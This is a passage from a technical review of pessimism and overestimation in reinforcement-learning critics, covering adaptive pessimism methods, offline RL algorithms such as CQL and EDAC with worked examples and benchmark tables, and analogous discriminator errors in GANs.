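Across all nine environments, the best level of pessimism, β, was 0 in three, 0.125 in four, 0.375 in one and 0.5 in one. The differences between levels are often large. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 tripled the score on Hopper, nearly halved it on HalfCheetah, and turned a successful spaceship landing into a failure. Small differences between neighboring levels are less informative, since the HalfCheetah scores go down, up and down again as β rises. Özalp also compared the critic's estimates with actual returns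 and found that the estimates tended to be too high where low levels did badly and too low where high levels did badly.

The results for HalfCheetah and Hopper agree with those of Moskovitz and colleagues, although the two algorithms measure uncertainty differently. In the TD3 ablation, the minimum also helped on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. The best level of pessimism therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task as well as the algorithm.

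Özalp argues that critics disagree about an action because the agent has too little data on it, which is a reason to try it. The penalty in his algorithm, STAC, is meant to target randomness that more data can't remove. When he replaced this penalty with the minimum of two critics, the score fell in eight of nine environments. But he had tuned STAC's β for each environment, and the minimum has no parameter to tune. With β = 0.125 everywhere, STAC would have scored higher in only five of the nine, so much of its advantage may come from the tuning.

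Penalizing randomness can also lower an agent's average reward. In a toy task, the agent had to reach a target, and the direct path crossed a zone that occasionally reduced its reward by 10. The direct path was best on average, but at higher levels of β the agent went around the zone. Özalp ran each level only once, as an illustration. The detour makes sense for someone who wants to avoid risk, but an agent meant to maximize its average reward does worse by taking it, even if its critic is perfect.

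### Adjusting pessimism during training

Nobody knows the right level of pessimism for a new task in advance, so several methods let the agent find it. They differ mainly in how they detect that the level is wrong.

Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, uses the agent's own score. Before each episode it draws one of the two levels described above, the average or the pessimistic value, and uses it in both the critic's target and the actor's updates. The choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a player repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only the payoff of the one picked. Each level has a weight *w*, and TOP draws it with a probability *p* proportional to *e*ʷ. If *R*ₘ is the return of episode *m*, the level used in that episode gets the new weight

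$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{R_m - R_{m-1}}{p}$$

Suppose the two levels are equally likely, the step size η is 0.1, and the return improves by 0.5 on a suitable scale. The weight of the level just used rises by 0.1, and its probability goes from 50 to 52.5 percent. If its probability had been only 10 percent, the same improvement would have added 0.5 to its weight. Dividing by the probability *p* compensates for TOP trying an unlikely level less often. The signal is noisy because an episode can go well by luck or because of what the agent learned under the other level.

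Moskovitz and colleagues tested TOP by adding it to TD3, along with critics that predict the distribution of returns. They also tested each change alone, which isolates the bandit's effect. The table shows five of their seven tasks, with scores averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | TD3 | With the bandit | With return distributions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,445 | 5,003 | 5,899 |
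| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 12,477 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,458 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,832 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 6,096 | 5,642 | 6,336 |

The bandit alone raised TD3's score by 44 percent on Ant and 30 percent on HalfCheetah, but by 2 percent or less on Hopper and Humanoid. The small gain on Hopper is expected, since TD3 is already pessimistic and pessimism works well on that task. Over a training run, the bandit shifted toward the optimistic level on Humanoid and the pessimistic one on Hopper. On Ant it grew more pessimistic until about halfway and then more optimistic. In the direct comparison on HalfCheetah and Hopper, TOP matched the better fixed level on each task. Changing the level during training therefore gave no clear gain on these two tasks over fixing the right level beforehand, but TOP didn't need that level to be set in advance.

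Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), from Cetin and Celiktutan, tries to measure the critic's bias directly. Its penalty is β times the average distance *d* between two critics' estimates. With two critics and β = 0.5, this gives the ordinary minimum. For each stored transition, GPL compares the penalized target with the critic's current estimate for the stored action:

$$B = r + \gamma\,\big[\hat{Q}(s',a') - \beta d\,\big] - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

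It raises β when *B* is positive on average and lowers it when *B* is negative. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 and critic values of 50 and 47 again give a target of 47.53. If the estimate for the stored action is 45, *B* is about 2.5 and β rises, whereas an estimate of 50 makes *B* about −2.5 and β falls.

The reasoning is that only the next action's estimate should be inflated, because the actor chose that action, but not the stored one, for its high score. Cetin and Celiktutan concede that this may not hold, because bias in the targets can spread to all of the critic's estimates. If every estimate is 20 too high, the target rises by 19.8 and the estimate for the stored action by 20. *B* then falls by 0.2, and GPL becomes slightly less pessimistic when it should become more so. They report that in practice GPL worked with various starting values of β and always seemed to improve on a fixed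 penalty.

Replacing the minimum with GPL in DrQv2, an algorithm that learns from camera images, raised the average score on 12 tasks from 545 to 620 after 1.5 million frames. The other settings were unchanged. The score reached 640 when the actor also used a lower β than the critic early in training, which encourages the actor to try uncertain actions. This change follows the advice of Ciosek and colleagues, and it helped most in the tasks where the agent tended to explore too little.

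GPL also reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid within 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than SAC and 2.5 times faster than REDQ, which draws two critics from ten. The comparison with REDQ is more informative, because GPL used more critics and more updates per step than ordinary SAC.

GPL adjusts β on the same data that trains the critic. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2025), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, argue that this risks overfitting, because a critic can match its targets closely on transitions it has trained on and still be wrong on others. Their method, Validation Pessimism Learning (VPL), keeps some transitions in a separate buffer that the actor and critic never train on. It adjusts β by gradient descent to reduce the squared gap between the pessimistic target and the critics' average estimate on this held-out data.

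Because VPL squares the gap, it can change β when GPL would not. Suppose the gap is +4 on one transition, where the critics disagree by 3, and −4 on another, where they disagree by 1. The average gap is zero, so GPL would leave β unchanged. VPL would raise β, because a larger penalty lowers the first target three times as much as the second, which reduces the total squared gap.

Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan show why a fixed level of pessimism can't be exactly right. A pessimistic critic can reach zero error only if its members stop disagreeing or the pessimism level β falls to zero, and in the paper's experiments the disagreement never vanished. They also prove that when the critic already underestimates, a pessimistic target is less accurate than the average of the members' estimates.

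The experiments compared VPL with TOP, GPL and a third adaptive method on 20 tasks, adding each to the same strong version of SAC. VPL scored 48 percent above that baseline with 2 updates per step and 27 percent above it with 16, and it outperformed the other methods. It added less than 4 percent to the running time. Holding data back slowed learning at first, but this disadvantage was gone by a million steps unless half of all the data went into the validation buffer. With fewer than about 250,000 steps, holding data back may do more harm than good. VPL also relies on GPL's assumption about stored actions, because the critic produces both the targets and the estimates even on held-out transitions.

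GPL did much worse in the 2025 comparison than in its own paper. One possible reason is that every method in the comparison had two critics, whereas Cetin and Celiktutan found that GPL needed a larger ensemble to learn quickly.

### Making the critic's errors smaller

All these methods assume that the critic makes large errors, and they adjust its estimates to compensate. The other approach is to train a better critic. In 2024, Nauman and colleagues compared the two approaches across 64 versions of SAC and concluded that general techniques for stabilizing neural networks mattered more than pessimism.

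They arranged the techniques in three groups. The first contained the minimum of two critics, TOP and GPL, and the second contained layer normalization, spectral normalization and weight decay, which all restrain the critic network. The third contained techniques meant to keep the networks able to learn, the most successful of which periodically reset all their parameters. Each version used either one or none of the three techniques in each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Half of the 14 tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that mostly have to walk or run, and half from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm handles objects. They ran each version with ten seeds per task.

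Layer normalization rescales the signals in a hidden layer so that, for every input, they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. Signals of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do signals of 100, 200 and 300. An unfamiliar action therefore can't get an enormous estimate just by making all the signals larger. Unlike a lower confidence bound, layer normalization doesn't subtract anything from the estimates of actions the agent knows little about, so it doesn't steer the actor away from them.

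When its network was regularized or periodically reset, SAC generally performed better without any of the three pessimistic methods. TOP was an exception on the Control Suite, and GPL was the least reliable of the three on both benchmarks. Taking the minimum helped in some walking and running tasks but severely hurt performance in MetaWorld. It also hurt performance on two Control Suite tasks, one with a hopping robot and one with a running four-legged robot. The other techniques made up for the loss on the four-legged robot but not on the hopper.

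The same study contains a plausible explanation for the MetaWorld result. Overestimation was far more common than underestimation on the Control Suite, but in most MetaWorld tasks the runs were spread about evenly between the two. A method that lowers every target makes the runs that underestimate worse.

Normalization may also make the minimum of two critics overcorrect. The minimum underestimates most when the actor has few separate errors to exploit, and normalization may reduce their number by giving neighboring actions similar errors. Nauman and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why a penalty helps an unstable critic and hurts a stable one.

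Layer normalization, like pessimism, does not help on every task. It was essential for the simulated dog, where versions that combined it with resets did well whichever pessimistic method they used. It did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, worked better. In a small test with camera images and three seeds, adding layer normalization raised the score on the hopping task from 75 to 116, but lowered it from 727 to 680 on a running task and from 173 to 88 on a task in which a two-link arm must swing upright.

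Recent algorithms also combine the two approaches. DSAC, a 2025 algorithm that Özalp used for comparison, predicts the distribution of returns and takes the minimum of two critics. With layer normalization in every algorithm, DSAC had the highest score in four of the nine environments, including Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah it reached 14,922, against 11,476 for SAC. Both algorithms take the minimum, so the minimum can't explain the difference, but it also didn't prevent DSAC from scoring high in an environment where STAC did best without pessimism.

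## Conservative critics when no new data can be collected

Learning from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, makes the optimizer's curse worse, because the agent can't try an overrated action and correct its estimate. But pessimism does less harm offline than online, because an agent that can't explore loses no new information by avoiding an uncertain action.

### Extrapolation error

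*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of actions that a dataset lacks. The critic trains only on recorded actions, but its targets include value estimates for the actions the current actor would take next. If the dataset contains no similar actions, those estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

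Missing data is the most obvious cause of extrapolation error, but there are others. The recorded outcomes may be unrepresentative. If a risky action succeeds half the time and the dataset contains three attempts, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three succeeded, in which case the critic learns that the action never fails. The critic also minimizes its average error over the dataset, so it fits common actions closely but may fit rare ones badly, even if the new policy chooses them often.

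These errors can make value estimates too low or too high, but the actor shifts toward actions whose values are overestimated. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that an overestimate can even help an online agent by leading it to collect data where it has little.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" shows how overestimation harms offline learning, using DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned with the same algorithm from the same stored transitions, but only one of them acted. The other did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. The likely reason is that only the acting agent tried the actions it overrated, so the data could correct only its errors. A large and varied dataset, collected with a lot of exploration noise, didn't solve the problem. When the data came from a trained expert, the learner soon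 abandoned the expert's actions for others that its critic overrated, and it failed to learn the task.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) allows only actions that resemble the recorded ones. A generative model proposes such actions, another network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. In finite environments without randomness, a simple version provably does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compares methods on Atari games, using data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ did better than all of them.

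BCQ restricts the agent's choice. A pessimistic critic leaves every action open but lowers the scores of actions with little data behind them.

### One familiar action and fifty unfamiliar ones

In an invented example, a dataset records 51 actions in the same state. One action was tried 100 times and averaged 0.5, which is also its true value. The other fifty have a true value of 0, but each was tried only once, and a single trial has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest result among the fifty is about 2.25 on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always choose one whose true value is 0, and will overestimate it by about 2.25.

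More trials of the familiar action wouldn't help, because its estimate is already accurate. Suppose instead the agent subtracts 3/√*n* from the average of an action tried *n* times, which is three times the standard deviation of that average. The familiar action's score drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the scores of the other fifty drop by 3. The agent now picks a worthless action only if that action's single trial came out above 3.2, which happens for at least one of the fifty about 3 percent of the time.

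Suppose that one of the fifty is excellent, with a true value of 2. Its single trial must also come out above 3.2 for it to be chosen, so the pessimistic agent picks it only about 11 percent of the time. The greedy agent, which subtracts nothing, picks it about 42 percent of the time.

| True values of the fifty | Greedy agent's average reward | Pessimistic agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All worth 0 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
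| One worth 2, the rest 0 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

When the excellent action exists, the greedy agent does better despite being wrong more than half the time. It would do better on average if more than about 73 percent of such problems had an excellent action. The penalty is therefore a good rule where untested actions are usually bad, and the dataset alone may not show whether they are.

### Which part of the loss pessimism removes

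Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split an offline agent's loss into three parts. For a single choice, let μ be an action's true value and μ̂ its estimate, let *a*\* be the best action, and let *â* be the chosen one. The loss is

$$\mu(a^*) - \mu(\hat a) = \underbrace{\hat\mu(\hat a) - \mu(\hat a)}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\mu(a^*) - \hat\mu(a^*)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\hat\mu(a^*) - \hat\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

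With fifty worthless actions, the greedy agent's loss of 0.5 is 2.25 + 0 − 1.75.

Spurious correlation is the estimate's error at the chosen action, which is the disappointment in the optimizer's curse. It tends to be positive because the same data determine both the error and the choice. Intrinsic uncertainty is the estimate's error at the truly best action. It averages zero for unbiased estimates because that action doesn't depend on the data. The optimization error is positive only if the agent fails to pick the action with the highest estimate.

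Pessimism removes the spurious correlation. Suppose the agent subtracts a penalty Γ(*a*) that is at least as large as the error in each action's estimate, and then picks the highest result. For any action *a*,

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a) \;\ge\; \mu(a) - 2\,\Gamma(a)$$

The outer inequalities hold because no error exceeds its penalty, and the middle one holds because *â* has the highest penalized estimate. The agent's choice is therefore at most 2Γ(*a*) worse than any action *a*, however little data the agent has on the other actions.

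In the example, the penalty of 3/√*n* exceeds all 51 errors at once about 87 percent of the time. When it does, the agent loses at most 0.6 relative to the familiar action. With 10,000 trials of that action instead of 100, it would lose at most 0.06. Relative to an excellent action tried once, the bound is 6, which is too large to be useful.

This is why the dataset needs to cover only one good policy. Earlier theories generally assumed that it covered every state and action reasonably well, which real data rarely do. Jin and colleagues extended the argument to tasks with *H* steps by working backward from the last step and subtracting a penalty at each one. If every penalty is large enough, the loss is at most

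$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\,\big]$$

The average is over the states and actions that the best policy π\* would visit, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't matter. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and the data cover the best policy well, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* recorded episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it. They also proved that, for such tasks, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and the length of an episode. The remaining error comes from intrinsic uncertainty, which no algorithm can remove.

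The guarantee requires a valid penalty. A formula provides one in the linear case, but there is no comparable formula for neural networks. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the theory to practical algorithms by assuming that the disagreement within an ensemble is a valid penalty. If all the critics overestimate the value of the same action, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

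### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating uncertainty at all. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the scores of actions the actor prefers and raises the scores of actions in the dataset. Let π be the actor's policy, π_D the policy that collected the data, and *y* the usual bootstrapped target. The critic minimizes

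$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic is a table, each value can be adjusted separately. Setting the derivative with respect to *Q*(*s*, *a*) to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

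An action's value ends up below its target if the actor picks the action more often than it appears in the data, and above its target if the actor picks it less often. Suppose the data contain action A 80 percent of the time and action B 20 percent, while the actor picks A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. With α = 1, B's value falls by 0.8/0.2 − 1 = 3, and A's rises by 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Averaged over the actor's choices, the value falls by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 2.25. This average reduction is never negative, and it is zero only if the actor picks each action as often as it appears in the data.

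CQL therefore gives a lower bound on the average value of the actor's policy in each state, but not on the value of every action. In the example, its value for A is too high. Without the term that raises the scores of recorded actions, the critic would underestimate every action, but it would also be more pessimistic, with an average reduction of 3.25 in the example.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a critic stored as a table, the bound holds with high probability if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error and the policy that collected the data gives every action some chance. They extended the result to linear critics and some neural networks, but not to deep networks in general. While the actor is still learning, it must also change slowly for the bound to hold, so they gave it a lower learning rate than the critic.

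Kumar and colleagues also showed that CQL in effect maximizes the return estimated from the dataset minus a penalty for departing from the data policy. This penalty is less selective than one based on uncertainty. An action that makes up 1 percent of the data gets the same penalty whether the dataset contains ten examples of it or ten million, unless someone lowers α. They note, however, that the α their proof requires shrinks as the dataset grows.

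In practice, conservative Q-learning replaces the average over the actor's choices with log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), a smooth version of the maximum over actions. For two actions valued at 5 and 1, this expression equals 5.02. Training therefore mainly lowers the highest values, which are the ones an actor would exploit.

The next table compares the critic's predicted policy values with the actual returns on three Hopper datasets. Positive numbers are overestimates.

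| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

CQL underestimated on all three datasets, as the theory predicts. Taking the minimum of two critics, which often works well online, failed completely here.

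The datasets come from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. CQL did about as well as the best earlier methods when one policy had collected the data, and far better when the data came from a mixture of policies. On data from a random and an expert two-legged walker, it scored 91, while no other method exceeded 3. In the medium-sized mazes, where a four-legged robot must combine parts of different recorded routes, it scored 61 and 54, compared with 0 and 8 for the best earlier methods. But on one dataset for a robotic hand that turns a pen, CQL scored about 40, while imitating the recorded actions scored 57.

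Kumar and colleagues also tested CQL on five Atari games. When trained on 1 percent of the data that a DQN agent had collected, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, against 384 for the best earlier method. With 10 percent of the data, one earlier method beat CQL on Seaquest and another beat it on Asterix. Pessimism helped most when data were scarcest, as the theory would suggest.

### Large ensembles and their targets

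An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that taking the minimum over an ensemble of critics can work offline if the ensemble is large enough. Their SAC-N is ordinary SAC with *N* critics instead of 2. Both the critics' target and the actor's objective use the smallest estimate, which acts like a lower confidence bound. The critics disagreed more about random actions than about actions from the data policy, so taking the minimum penalized random actions more.

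On some Hopper datasets, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics. An and colleagues traced this to similar slopes in the critics' estimates. If two critics agree on a recorded action and have slopes of 1.0 and 1.2 in some direction, moving the action by 0.5 in that direction makes their estimates differ by only 0.1, so the actor can move away from the data with almost no penalty. If the slopes are 1 and −1, the same move makes the estimates differ by 1. Their method, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that pushes the critics' slopes apart, and it needs fewer than 50 critics on the same tasks.

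The scores below are averages over 18 D4RL datasets for three simulated robots, with four seeds each.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 49.9 |
| SAC with 2 critics | 16.2 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

SAC-N differs from SAC only in the number of critics, so the gain from 16.2 to 84.5 is strong evidence that the additional pessimism helps. EDAC and SAC-N also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, which suggests they avoid some of CQL's indiscriminate caution. But EDAC trains its critics to disagree near the data, so their disagreement isn't purely a measure of how limited the data are.

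Large ensembles can still fail on small datasets. On a dataset of only 5,000 transitions of people turning a pen with the robotic hand, SAC-N scored 9.5, compared with 25.8 for plain imitation and 52.1 for EDAC. Results for the same method also vary between papers, so small differences between methods on these benchmarks mean little. An and colleagues reported 100.3 for SAC-N on Hopper's medium dataset, but a comparison table in *GEM* lists 40.8. When An and colleagues ran CQL on a walker dataset, it scored 76.8, while the published score was 32.6.

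SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics toward the same pessimistic target. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue that this can produce optimistic estimates. When a network fits one action, its estimates for other actions change too, and some may move in the opposite direction. A penalty in the shared target can therefore raise the estimate for another action.

In an invented example, an action's estimate depends on two later estimates, with weights of 1 and −0.5, for which the critics' standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. With a shared target, the total penalty is 1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, so the estimate rises by 0.4. If each critic instead learns from its own estimates, its errors carry through to the final value, and the penalty is the standard deviation of that value across critics, which can't be negative. If the errors are independent, this penalty is √(0.1²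 + 0.5²) = 0.51.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general result for infinitely wide networks, a theoretical limit in which training is easier to analyze. They also simulated small random problems with linear critics, excluding those where learning would diverge. Of 1,000 simulations, 221 gave an optimistic bonus instead of a penalty.

Their own method, MSG, trains each critic separately, with its own targets, and applies the lower confidence bound only when it updates the actor. They report that MSG beat the best earlier methods by a wide margin on the maze tasks, and that separate targets were critical to its performance. Ensembles designed to use less compute than fully separate networks didn't match it on the harder tasks. The high scores of SAC-N and EDAC show that shared targets often work despite the risk, but separate targets are safer when the critics' disagreement is the main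 protection against overestimation.

### Worst cases, averages and wrong rewards

Optimistic and neutral rules can do about as well as pessimistic ones in the worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied single choices from a fixed dataset. The rules they compared add a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate, subtract a multiple of it, or leave the estimate unchanged. All of these rules are minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule has a substantially smaller loss in its own worst case.

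The setting with one familiar and fifty unfamiliar actions shows how this can happen. Suppose one of the 51 actions has a positive value and the rest are worth 0. The greedy agent does worst when the valuable action is the familiar one and is worth about 1.7. It then loses about 1.5 on average, because estimation error usually makes some worthless action look better. The pessimistic agent loses about as much in its own worst case, when the valuable action is one of the unfamiliar ones and is worth about 2.2.

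Xiao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do as well as possible on every individual problem when it can't collect new data. They then justified pessimism with a different criterion, which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the dataset. Under this criterion, missing a good action that was tried 100 times is a worse failure than missing one that was tried once. This fits the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, whose bound is small only when the data cover a good policy. Someone who cares equally about both failures has less reason to be pessimistic.

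The case for pessimism is weaker still if the goal is a high average over many problems. Smith and Winkler's greedy rule, which chooses the action with the highest posterior mean, does best by that standard, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that no pessimistic policy learned offline does better. Suppose that the true values of the fifty actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest single-trial result then averages 3.18, but half of that is luck, so the action that produced it is worth 1.59 on average, over three times as much as the familiar one. A penalty of 3 would still keep the agent on the familiar action about 55 percent of the time. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) notes that the greedy and pessimistic rules agree when every estimate is equally uncertain.

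These results don't justify trusting a neural critic's estimates as they are, because those estimates, unlike posterior means, aren't corrected for luck. SAC averaged only 16.2 with two critics, which shows how poorly an agent can perform without enough protection against overestimation.

Another objection concerns the benchmarks. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on many datasets, offline agents learned good and safe policies even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. The paper attributes this to pessimism combined with biases in how people collect data. A pessimistic agent has an incentive to stay within the states and actions that the data cover over time. If recordings of a walking robot contain long stretches of walking and stop soon after a fall, an agent can stay within the data only by staying upright, whatever its rewards are.

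A high benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that the critic learned accurate values. In the comparison by An and colleagues, imitation alone averaged 49.9, so staying close to the data already helps a lot. Testing the same method with all rewards set to zero would show how much of its score depends on the rewards. This robustness is useful to someone who wants a safe robot, but it depends on the dataset. The same caution would keep an agent behaving badly if the data contained mostly bad behavior.

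### How much pessimism recent methods use

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to make conservative critics less pessimistic. Most offline methods build a target from one recorded reward and the critic's estimate for the next state, but their method uses several consecutive recorded rewards before relying on the critic. This draws the learned values toward those of the policy that collected the data, which keeps the agent near the data with a weaker penalty. It also makes the target harder for the actor to exploit, because the actor can't inflate recorded rewards. Kim and Oh prove that their method does at least as well as the data policy, and report that it consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL.

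Other recent work adds pessimism. Soffair and Katz tested their extra penalty for disagreement on TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3 that also rewards the actor for imitating the data. They report higher scores across datasets from random, medium and expert policies, so penalizing uncertain values still helped when the actor was already kept near the data.

The amount of pessimism an agent needs also depends on how widely it searches. When it acts, *GEM* samples many candidate actions, up to 1,024 in its standard setting, and takes the one with the highest score. Because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one with a very high error, *GEM* scores each candidate by

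$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \lambda\,\sigma(s,a) + w\,z(s,a)$$

where the first two terms are a lower confidence bound with λ in place of β, and *z* measures how likely the action is under a model of the recorded behavior, relative to the other candidates. The term for data support can catch an action that every critic overrates, while the term for disagreement can catch an uncertain value even for a common action.

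On three HalfCheetah datasets, *GEM* scored higher than CQL but lower than EDAC. *GEM* chose λ and *w* after training by trying different settings on a validation protocol. If this validation involved running the policies in the simulator, it used feedback that a hospital with only old records wouldn't have. Choosing the right amount of pessimism would then be harder for the hospital than these benchmark scores suggest.

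## Discriminator errors and the GAN generator

An offline critic never receives new data on the actions it overrates. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, trains on fresh samples from the generator, including those the generator produced by following the discriminator's errors. The generator still exploits these errors, but each one tends to last only until the discriminator learns from the new samples.

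### The optimal discriminator

A discriminator *D* scores each sample between 0 and 1, as its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. In the original GAN, the discriminator learns to maximize the following objective, and the generator *G* learns to minimize it:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here *p*_data(*x*) and *p*_G(*x*) measure how common a sample *x* is in the real data and in the generator's output. For a single sample, the best score maximizes *p*_data log *D* + *p*_G log(1 − *D*). Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, set the derivative of this expression to zero and obtain the optimal discriminator:

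$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

A sample that is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output should score 0.75. Once the generator matches the data exactly, every sample should score 0.5.

A real discriminator learns from a limited number of images and must extrapolate to the rest, so its score is *D*\*(*x*) plus an error ε(*x*). The generator follows the slope of the whole score, just as a DDPG actor follows the slope of its critic. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) describes the ideal slope in terms of the score's log-odds, log(*D*/(1 − *D*)), whose optimal value is log *p*_data − log *p*_G. This value rises toward samples that the generator produces too rarely. Where the error rises faster than this value falls, the generator moves toward samples that the discriminator overrates.

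### A high score where there are no data

In an invented example, there are only three possible samples, A, B and C. Half the real data are A and half are B, but the generator produces only A. C has appeared in neither the real data nor the generator's output, so nothing in training determines its score, and the discriminator happens to score it 0.95.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the real data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
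| Share of the generator's output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal score | 0.33 | 1 | undefined |
| Learned score | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Optimal score once the generator produces only C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The generator moves to C, which has the highest score, when it should start producing some B. The discriminator's next batch then contains many generated samples of C and no real ones, so the update lowers C's score toward 0, and the generator moves to A or B. If the discriminator were frozen, C would keep its score of 0.95 and the generator would stay there.

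Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran a version of this comparison on real models. They trained a small language model (the student) to imitate the answers of GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). A discriminator learned to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student used that score as its reward. When they trained the discriminator beforehand and then froze it, the student went wrong after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

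The frozen discriminator probably failed because it had never seen the long answers that the student began to write. It had seen plenty of the student's earlier answers, so it didn't fail for lack of training. But Chi and colleagues evaluated only checkpoints whose answers were an acceptable length, so their main results can't rule out some drift in length even with an updated discriminator.

### Whether this is overestimation

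We can check a critic's estimates against actual returns, but it is less clear what to compare a discriminator's score with, because a sample's optimal score falls when the generator produces more of it. If the generator in the example had switched to producing only B, B's optimal score would have dropped from 1 to 0.33, even though B is realistic and its earlier score was right.

Pfau and Vinyals describe a GAN as an actor-critic problem in which the environment randomly shows either a real or a generated image and gives a reward of 1 for a real one. The actor, which is the generator, cannot affect this reward, so the true policy gradient is always zero and any apparent gain is temporary. Measured against the true reward, any rise in the generator's score is an overestimate, even when its images are improving.

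A more useful standard is the score that an optimal discriminator would give if the generator produced only a few samples of a given kind. For B, that score is close to 1, so the learned score of 0.90 is slightly too low. For C, it is 0, so the learned score is too high by 0.95. The optimizer's curse applies to errors measured this way, since the generator picked C over B because C's error was larger.

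Once a discriminator overestimates C, the error develops differently from a critic's in two ways. A discriminator doesn't bootstrap, so the overestimate never enters another sample's training target. Correcting it also requires no exploration, because the generator provides evidence against C as soon as it produces C. Both differences make pessimism less necessary for a discriminator that keeps learning.

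### Training against several discriminators

Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, tried something close to pessimism anyway. They trained one generator against *N* discriminators, each of which maximizes its own objective *V*ᵢ. To make the discriminators err differently, they varied the networks' sizes and gave each one a different part of every batch. The generator minimizes a weighted average of the objectives:

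$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i V_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda V_j}}$$

An objective *V* of 0 means that a discriminator separates real from generated samples perfectly, while one that always outputs 0.5 has a *V* of −1.39. The harshest discriminator is therefore the one with the highest *V*. With λ = 0, the generator trains against the plain average of the discriminators' objectives, and as λ grows, this approaches the objective of the harshest discriminator alone. For two discriminators at −0.4 and −1.2, the plain average is −0.8, the harshest gives −0.4, and λ = 1 gives −0.65.

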